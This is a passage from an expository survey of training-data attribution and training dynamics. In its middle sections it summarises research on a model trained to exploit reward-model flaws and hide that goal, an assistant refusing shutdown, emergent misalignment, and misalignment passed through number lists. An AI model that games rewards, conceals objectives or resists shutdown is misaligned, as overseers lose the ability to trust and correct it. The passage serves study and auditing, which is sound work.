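2. Now give the example z a small extra weight ε. The best weights are those where ∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, with ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on z alone.
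3. Close to θ*, the slope of the average loss is approximately H(θ − θ*). H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes when each weight changes. In one dimension it is simply the curvature of the loss.
4. Substituting this into step 2 and solving gives θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

Multiplying by the slope of m turns the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour:

change in m ≈ −ε ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

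To estimate the effect of removing one of N examples, one sets ε = −1/N, which cancels the example's weight in the average.

A model with a single weight θ can show how accurate the estimate is. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 6. At that θ, the slope of the loss on 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, and the curvature is 1. With ε = −¼, the formula predicts that removing 12 changes θ by −(−¼) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

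The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers. Without 12, only three of the four terms remain, so the curvature drops to ¾ of its previous value, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true change of −2. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For a mean of N numbers, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is 75% here and 99.9% for a thousand numbers.

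A major advantage of this method is that it requires no retraining. Once an analyst has computed H⁻¹ times the gradient of m, she can score each training example with one dot product.

### Why neural networks are harder

One obstacle is the size of the Hessian. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with 810 million weights it has about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, which makes it too large for any computer to store, let alone invert.

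A deeper problem is that the inverse may not exist. Suppose a network with two weights in a row, u and v, multiplies its input by u × v. If it should learn to multiply by 6, the weights (2, 3) work, and so do (1, 6) and every other pair with the same product. These solutions form the flat floor of a valley in the loss. The curvature along the floor is zero, and the formula would have to divide by it. Where a retrained network ends up in the valley also depends on its starting weights, which the formula leaves out. Engineers usually stop training before the loss has levelled out, so even step 1 of the derivation fails.

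Researchers get around the flat directions by adding a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, studied what this does to the answer. They compared influence estimates with the results of retraining without an example, and split the disagreement into five parts:

- retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate starts from the finished ones;
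- damping holds the estimate close to the finished weights;
- retraining to convergence adds the effect of longer training;
- the formula treats a curved response as a straight line;
- software solves the equations only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the gap. In most networks, the other two were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of what they called the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how the finished network would change if it were made to fit an example worse while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to what they were. This can be useful for finding mislabelled examples, and they argue that it is sometimes preferable to retraining, which mixes in the effect of extra training. But it doesn't answer the data scientist's question or the applicant's.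 It concerns a small adjustment to a model that has already learned from the example, so it may miss changes that the example started early in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, still reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

### Attribution for language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest model tried before had 300 million. The paper's approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables hold roughly two million numbers instead of a trillion.

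Grosse and colleagues used a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down as one of their test cases. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the conversation, such as "continue existing", but hardly any had a related meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The researchers saw the same shift from shared words to shared themes in other examples. They also found that a passage lost nearly all its influence if the phrases related to the question came after those related to the answer.

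No single passage had much influence on the model's answer. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the answer by e, about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means an increase of about 11%, and higher scores were rare. In the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. A list of the ten most influential passages therefore leaves out most of the influence.

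These findings depend on the scores being accurate. Grosse and colleagues checked them against the response function of Bae and colleagues, on small networks and the 810-million-weight model, because retraining would have taken too much computation. They searched at least ten million passages, only a fraction of the training text, and covered only one type of layer. They also analysed pretrained models, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The shift towards shared themes is plausible, but no experiment has shown that removing the story about Hal would make a model more willing to be shut down.

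*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches training data for text matching a model's answer, instead of estimating which documents influenced the answer. It works with the open OLMo models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights, and searches all 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of their training data. The developers first sort every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, as in a dictionary. To find the longest match for a phrase, the software looks up where the phrase would fall in this order and checks the entries just before and after it. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

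When a model correctly answered a competition maths problem, OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation word for word in the training data. Liu and colleagues caution against treating such documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned a phrase from many other places, and its answer may depend on documents that express the idea in other words. OLMoTrace can also miss copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but above 15 tokens it did much worse than a competing method, because every renamed variable breaks the match.

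Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, measures the causal effect of training examples on a single training run. It fixes the seed and the order of the data, so that training becomes one long calculation from the weight given to each example to the model's final output. It then works backwards through every step, adding up each example's influence. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, which influence functions only approximate.

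They tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining, and recording the loss on a test example. They repeated this with other random subsets. For a small image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate with up to 20% of the data removed, as expected from a linear estimate.

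This method agrees with retraining far better than any other here, but its scope is narrow. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma, an existing model, meaning they continued its training on a smaller dataset, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The Gemma results therefore concern the fine-tuning examples, not the text from which Gemma learned English. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard procedures often don't. Finally, explaining the loss on a single test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so a thousand test examples would take as much as several thousand training runs.

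Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian in another way. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of the trained model, chosen so that copies with low loss are more likely. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a test example tend to rise and fall together across the copies, the training example gets a high score:

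influence of z on m = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), m(θ))

In the four-number example, the copies of θ follow a bell curve around 6 with a variance of ¼. The covariance between the loss on 12 and θ is −6 × ¼ = −1.5, so the influence of 12 is +1.5 and removing it should change θ by −1.5. The ordinary formula predicts the same change. For networks, the two predictions can differ because the covariance also reflects the shape of the valley beyond its curvature at one point.

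In retraining tests on an image classifier, the new scores were about as accurate as EK-FAC's but took roughly five times as much compute. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, they were less accurate than EK-FAC's, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of drawing representative copies. On the largest Pythia models they tested, the new method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they didn't compare accuracy because retraining would have taken too much compute.

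| Method | Largest language model | Check against retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion weights | None; compared with the response function of Bae and colleagues | A large one-off calculation, then one pass over each passage searched |
| OLMoTrace | 32 billion | None; finds matching text, not causes | About 4.5 seconds per answer, after indexing all the data |
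| MAGIC | 2 billion, fine-tuning only | Correlation of 0.97 with 1% of the data removed | 3 to 5 training runs per test example |
| Bayesian influence functions | 2.8 billion, for illustrations | As good as EK-FAC on images, worse on a 14-million-weight language model | Thousands of altered copies, each run on all the examples studied |

The methods in the table that have been used on the largest models have the weakest evidence that their answers are right. The method with the best evidence has been used only on the last stage of training a fairly small model.

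More recent papers haven't resolved this. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies found that influence estimates for language models correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers reweight or filter the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard keyword search beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses to it on others. But many of these benchmarks test whether a method finds documents that state a given fact, and the model may have learned the fact from other documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim.

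Influence scores can be useful even when removing the highest-scoring documents has little effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to look for the causes of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Whole documents were too coarse a unit, since many owed their scores to common function words or to one odd token in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and their neighbours during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, in models with up to a billion weights.

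### An audit with the weights and the data

Most attribution starts from a behaviour somebody has already noticed, but an auditor may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used a game to study this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

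The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and held back the other five. It exploited those five too, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit to the objective when asked.

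Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, while a fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. All three teams with full access identified the objective within the three days allowed, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team did not. The methods that worked included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective.

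The game doesn't show that auditors need both the weights and the data, because no team had just one of them. The data alone might have been enough, since they included documents that described the flaws in plain English. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams also consisted of different people, with different skills. The game does show that people with both the weights and the data can find a planted objective fairly quickly. Testing whether either is enough alone would require several teams with only the weights and several with only the data, and preferably more than one hidden objective.

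The teams also had access to the training data, which real auditors may not have because companies often don't disclose it. They could find the cause of the behaviour by reading the right documents, but other experiments show that this isn't always possible.

### Effects that go beyond the text

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code, as someone who read the examples would expect. But it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and to give dangerous advice to people whose questions had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. The rate was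 lower on a broader set of questions.

In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become misaligned. The misalignment therefore depended on what supplying the insecure code implied about the assistant, not on the code itself. A filter that scanned only the code would have treated the two datasets as identical.

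Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) have since reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using quite different data, namely bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights. It is evidently not limited to GPT-4o or to training on code.

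In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside the model by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that stood out, which they called a "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

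If this is right, the 6,000 examples were only part of the cause, because they strengthened a feature the model had already learned from a vast amount of earlier text about villains and the way they talk. The same examples might do little to a model without that feature. Matlin and colleagues account for this dependence by defining the value of a change to the data as conditional on the weights at that point in training, the rest of the mixture and the amount of training still to come. An attribution method that covers only the fine-tuning data, as MAGIC did with Gemma, could correctly identify which examples of insecure code mattered most and still miss the contribution of the earlier text about villains.

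### Traits hidden in numbers

A careful reader could see something wrong with the data that causes emergent misalignment, but not with the data that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

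The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, misalignment. This time the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. They also asked language models to detect the trait in the data, but the models failed.

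The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, influenced students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on a different model. The only exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could influence each other. This fits the pattern because, according to their developers, both started from the same weights.

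Suppose a model has two weights, the first of which controls its preference for owls. The model outputs a number that rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher is a copy of this model with its first weight raised by 3, so its output is 3 higher. The student is an unaltered copy, trained for one small step, with learning rate η, to match the teacher's output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the first weight rises by 3η and the second by 6η. The student's preference for owls increases slightly, although it was trained only to output a higher number. In a different model, raising the owl weight by 1 might lower the output by 1. Training that model to output a number 3 higher would reduce its owl weight by 3η.

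Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Write t for the teacher's small change in weights and J for the table of how each output depends on each weight at the shared start. The student's step is ηJᵀJt, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

tᵀ(ηJᵀJt) = η|Jt|²

which is never negative. So a sufficiently small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. The proof covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many, but an experiment with handwritten digits points the same way. A student network learned only to copy some extra outputs of its teacher, which had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise. It then recognised more than half of the digits in a test set, provided that it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

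Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect in language models to a small share of the tokens. At most points in a list of numbers, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves another animal would write the same token. At a few points they would differ, and leaving those tokens out of the student's training removed most of the effect. Rewording the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it, so accidental transmission is less likely than the original results might suggest. But the decisive numbers don't look unusual. To find them, the researchers had to compare what teachers with different favourite animals would have written at each point, which requires the models as well as the text.

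## The learning algorithm as a cause of what the model learned

The lists of numbers that made one student model favour owls had no such effect on a student that started from different weights. The starting weights are part of the learning algorithm, and changing any part of it can change what a model learns from the same data, even from a single training example.

### One example and three models

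Take a linear model with two weights and no constant:

prediction = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

A linear model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no bias has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 and so fit the example perfectly. The learning algorithm determines which of these pairs the model learns.

Let the loss be half the squared error. Each step of gradient descent then adds

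η × (5 − prediction) × (1, 2)

to the weights. With η = 0.1 and both weights starting at 0, the first prediction is 0, so the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) and the weights become (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5. The error has halved, and it halves again at every step, so the weights approach (1, 2).

If the weights start at (3, 0), the first prediction is already 3, so the initial error is smaller. The weights move in the same direction as before and approach (3.4, 0.8). Since w₂ always rises by twice as much as w₁, the quantity 2w₁ − w₂ never changes. It is 0 throughout the first run and 6 throughout the second, so the weights still depend on their starting values however long training lasts.

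A different algorithm that picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights would return (0, 2.5). Minimizing that sum is a standard way to get a model that uses few features.

| Learning algorithm | Weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (2, 4) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 10 | 3.4 |
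| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0, 2.5) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The three models agree on (2, 4) and on every other input whose second feature is twice the first. If all the inputs in a developer's archive follow this pattern, so will the test set, and the models will get identical scores. More examples from the archive wouldn't distinguish them. Adding one example with the input (1, 0) would determine both weights.

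The second model's first weight started at 3, and training raised it only to 3.4. Attributing the model to its data would therefore leave most of that weight unexplained.

Starting from zero also introduces an arbitrary preference. Among all the perfect fits, gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, here 1² + 2² = 5, though nothing in the training example supports that choice. Researchers call such preferences the inductive bias of a learning algorithm.

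### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same problem in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.25 and D is 20, but also if β is 1.2 and D is 1. Early case counts look much the same in both cases, but 48% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and only 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early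 data by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on distorted ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies typically gave different labels to 16% of the images, despite their nearly equal accuracy.

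The seed can also affect social bias. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, while scores on the similarity task varied only from 0.87 to 0.90. An auditor examining one model could have reported a strong gender association or a fairly weak one, depending on its seed.

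Retraining with several seeds can therefore help locate the cause of a flaw. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the wrong solution fits the training data well. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in the photographs used to train a skin-cancer classifier, so the marks did predict the diagnosis. Any good model trained on those photographs would probably rely on the ink. If a flaw appears in only some runs, the data allowed a better solution, and the seed determined whether the model learned it. A flaw that appears in every run points to the data, or to a part of the algorithm that all the runs share.

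Training runs with different random seeds sometimes fall into distinct groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The seed set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that only checks whether the sentences share the same words will wrongly accept the second inference. Some of the models made this mistake far more often than others.

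To see how these models were related, the researchers mixed the weights of two models,

θ = α θ₁ + (1 − α) θ₂

and measured the loss as α went from 0 to 1. For two models that relied on shared words, the loss stayed low all the way, and the same was true of two models that avoided this mistake. Between a model of one kind and a model of the other, the loss rose to a barrier in the middle. The group to which a model belonged, which the researchers worked out from ordinary test sentences alone, predicted how it would do on the trick sentences.

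A barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently. The earlier network that multiplies its input by u × v multiplies it by 6 with weights of either (2, 3) or (−2, −3), but by 0 with the weights halfway between them, (0, 0). The evidence that the two groups of BERT models follow different strategies therefore comes from the trick sentences. The groups also differed somewhat in their ordinary test scores, so this is a less pure case of underspecification than the image classifiers.

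The order of the training examples alone can produce such a split. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. They all started from the same pretrained weights, so only the order of the examples varied. In the two setups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on three unfamiliar sets of images, while one or two did much worse on all three. Five runs are too few to estimate how often training fails in this way.

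### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also compute the same answers in different ways. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds whole numbers by adding angles on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many use another method. They named the method of adding angles the clock and the new one the pizza.

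Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The clock multiplies the coordinates of the two input points to add their angles, while the pizza takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both come to 4. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint of its two inputs is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

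The two methods give a possible answer c different scores. With w = 2πk/59 for a whole number k, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. A pizza network's answers are therefore least confident for nearly opposite pairs, and it needs several circles, with the numbers in different orders, to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

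The architecture largely determines which method a network learns. The clock has to multiply its inputs, and attention makes this possible. The pizza needs absolute values, which the network's other layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that runs from 0, where a network attends equally to everything, to 1, where it has normal attention. With the same training data, networks below a certain value mostly learned the pizza and networks above it mostly learned the clock. This value was higher for wider networks. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles at all. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how these networks add.

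Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both approximately follow the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. In both kinds of network, a group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number. Each group rules out some answers, and combining the groups leaves a single answer.

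If this is right, the learning algorithm made less difference than it first seemed, since training found the same general strategy in both cases. But the difference still matters for predicting where a network is likely to fail. Damage or noise will tend to affect a pizza network's answers for nearly opposite numbers first, and we couldn't tell that from the general strategy alone.

### Studying the recipe first

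If one dataset can lead to such different models, it may be better to study the procedure that creates them than to analyse each model separately. Lillicrap and Kording argue for this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn how that code works in a course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and researchers asked how it tells a cat from a dog could do little more than point to those weights.

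Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people understand networks best through their learning rules, architectures and loss functions. They suspect that the weights contain too much detail about the world for any short description. They also argue that someone who knows how a network learned can change those methods to train a network for a different task. Without that knowledge, a person can do little with a trained network beyond its original task.

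They are not as optimistic about the data. One person could read every image and label in a dataset to another, but the listener would not grasp the whole. They therefore propose understanding the short recipe and accepting that the data it turns into weights are too vast to take in.

The argument establishes that the training recipe is easier to understand than the weights, but not that understanding the recipe explains much about any particular model. The same training code can produce a classifier that recognises wolves by their shape or one that recognises them by the snow in the background. Similarly, the recipe for training networks on modular addition was well known before anyone found the "pizza" algorithm in the networks it produced.

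Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, gives a different reason for looking at their history. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she warns that researchers who see only a finished model may mistake leftovers of training for working parts. She compares these leftovers to the human tailbone, which makes little sense to someone who knows nothing about our ancestors. Networks could have similar remnants because they behave so differently early and late in training. A language model, for example, first relies mostly on which words tend to follow one another, and learns more complex linguistic patterns later.

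A good example is the selective neuron, which responds strongly to images of one class, such as cats, and hardly at all to others. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that networks did better when researchers stopped these neurons from developing during training, which suggests that an image classifier does not need them to recognise cats.

This experiment shows that training can produce a good classifier without selective neurons, but not whether a particular trained classifier relies on its selective neurons. That depends on the classifier's own weights, and a network can rely on a part that a better-trained network would not have.

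Saphra points out that removing neurons from the finished network may give a misleading answer to the second question. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to every output and another subtracts 10. Removing either one shifts every output by 10, so both appear essential, although together they contribute nothing. A researcher with only the finished weights could discover this by removing both at once, but a network with a thousand neurons has nearly half a million pairs to try, and the interaction may involve more than two neurons. Checkpoints could help narrow the search, for example by showing that the two neurons developed together.

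### What checkpoints have revealed

Researchers can use checkpoints to see when a structure formed and what else changed at the time. The best-known example is induction heads, attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the latest word is "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, early in training. At the same time, language models become much better at in-context learning, which means using information from earlier in the text.

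Researchers can find induction heads in a model's final weights, and can show that the heads matter for some predictions by removing them. But they need the model's training history to see that the heads and in-context learning appeared together. This timing is evidence that one depends on the other, though a third change could have caused both. Later research has complicated the link. *Position*, by Biderman and colleagues, cites a 2023 finding that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, and a 2025 finding that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights. A researcher who examined only an early checkpoint or only the final one could therefore misjudge how important these heads are.

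Experiments on grammar provide stronger evidence, because the researchers also intervened in training. In BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds nests", one such head links "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another links it to its object, "nests". In 2019, one team observed this pattern in finished models, and another found that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others. These findings suggested that BERT uses these heads to handle grammar.

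Chen and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a paper that Saphra co-wrote and describes in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. They first compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differed in their random seed. If the specialised heads matter for grammar, models with a stronger pattern should do better on grammatical tests. The strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with either the test results or the models' loss.

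In three new training runs, the attention pattern appeared suddenly after about 20,000 steps, together with a steep drop in the loss. Once the pattern had levelled off, the models' grammar scores jumped. When Chen and colleagues then changed the training to encourage the pattern, both the pattern and the improvement in grammar appeared earlier. When they suppressed it, the sudden rise never came and the models' grammar remained poor throughout.

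These experiments are good evidence that the attention pattern helps BERT acquire grammar. They are weaker evidence about how finished models process a sentence, since a structure can be necessary for learning something and matter less afterwards. Suppressing the pattern may also have disrupted other functions of the attention heads. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training improved the models' overall performance in the long run, but encouraging it did not. A researcher might have dismissed the pattern as unimportant after studying only the 25 finished models, and would probably have overrated it after running only the removal experiment.

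Training history also helped explain the two groups of BERT models that Juneja and colleagues found. From the finished models alone, they could not rule out that the models relying on shared words had only learned more slowly and would have joined the better group with more training. They looked at checkpoints from a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some models near the boundary between the groups moved to the better group, but those near the centre of the worse group became more firmly part of it as training continued, so more training would not have helped them.

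A smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements in separate skills. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, which found such improvements only when the researchers split the loss by type of example. If a model learns a hundred skills, each suddenly but at a different time, the total loss falls in a hundred small steps that together look smooth. A 2025 study found that language models' predictions first follow how common each word is, then which pairs of words are common, then which triples, and so on. This order held for models of different sizes and architectures.

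Some findings about stages hold across seeds while the details vary. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) followed tiny two-layer language models, which represent each token with eight numbers, as they learned to sort tokens into categories. In all three runs, a smooth boundary between the categories formed within 5,000 steps. Biderman and colleagues also report a 2024 comparison of checkpoints from models of several sizes. The general mechanisms were consistent, but the components that carried them out kept changing. A claim such as "this neuron detects the indirect object" may therefore be true of one checkpoint but not the next, even if the model performs the task in much the same way.

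### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues object to the habit of trying to fix models only after training them. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that produced mostly white men when users asked for a chief executive. By their account, OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's bias.

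They propose to judge progress towards a science of AI by three abilities. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before training begins. The second is to intervene during training when a model is developing undesirable properties. For example, if a checkpoint shows signs that the model is beginning to memorise private information, developers could change the remaining training data. The third and hardest is to design a training procedure that reliably produces the properties they want.

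Researchers can already forecast a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and the available computing power. AI companies use these forecasts to plan training runs and to notice when something has gone wrong. Predictions of more specific properties are less accurate. For example, researchers have tried to predict which passages a large model will memorise from a dataset presented in a fixed order. Predictions based on checkpoints of the model itself were better than those based on smaller, fully trained models, but neither were good enough.

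Designing a training process to produce a chosen behavior is further off. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the real share. Several studies have found that matching those shares in the training images isn't sufficient, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the goal.

They admit that having all three abilities would not amount to understanding. One can predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands of them, without knowing why either works. Still, if a supposed theory of training provided none of the three abilities, that would be a strong sign that it explains very little.

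Many of these arguments come from overlapping groups of researchers. Saphra also co-wrote *Position* and the paper by Juneja and colleagues. The experiments on grammar and on the groups of BERT models support her view, but they aren't independent endorsements of it.

### Knowing the code and knowing what it will produce

In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra grants that a model's finished weights alone are enough for simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information is available inside the model. The circular addition algorithm shows that they can sometimes support much stronger claims. She also accepts that watching training can't establish a cause, which is why the grammar experiments needed the runs in which Chen and colleagues suppressed or encouraged the attention pattern. Biologists studying antibiotic resistance likewise have to expose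 bacteria to the drugs.

A more serious difficulty is that training may be as hard to understand as the model it produces. Stein and Raidl argue that this learning opacity comes from the training process itself, not from a lack of access to it.

What a model learns can depend on how training starts. Engineers draw the initial weights from a probability distribution, and Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which changing one parameter of that distribution determined whether a network learned its task or failed to learn at all. What a model learns also depends on the training data. In another experiment they cite, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the retrained model's predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images.

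The remaining reason is feedback between the weights. The slope of the loss determines how each weight changes, but that slope depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. No one has found a manageable formula for where this process ends in realistic networks, so researchers mostly have to train a network and observe the result. They then face the usual problems of experimental science, such as poorly defined concepts and results that other teams can't reproduce.

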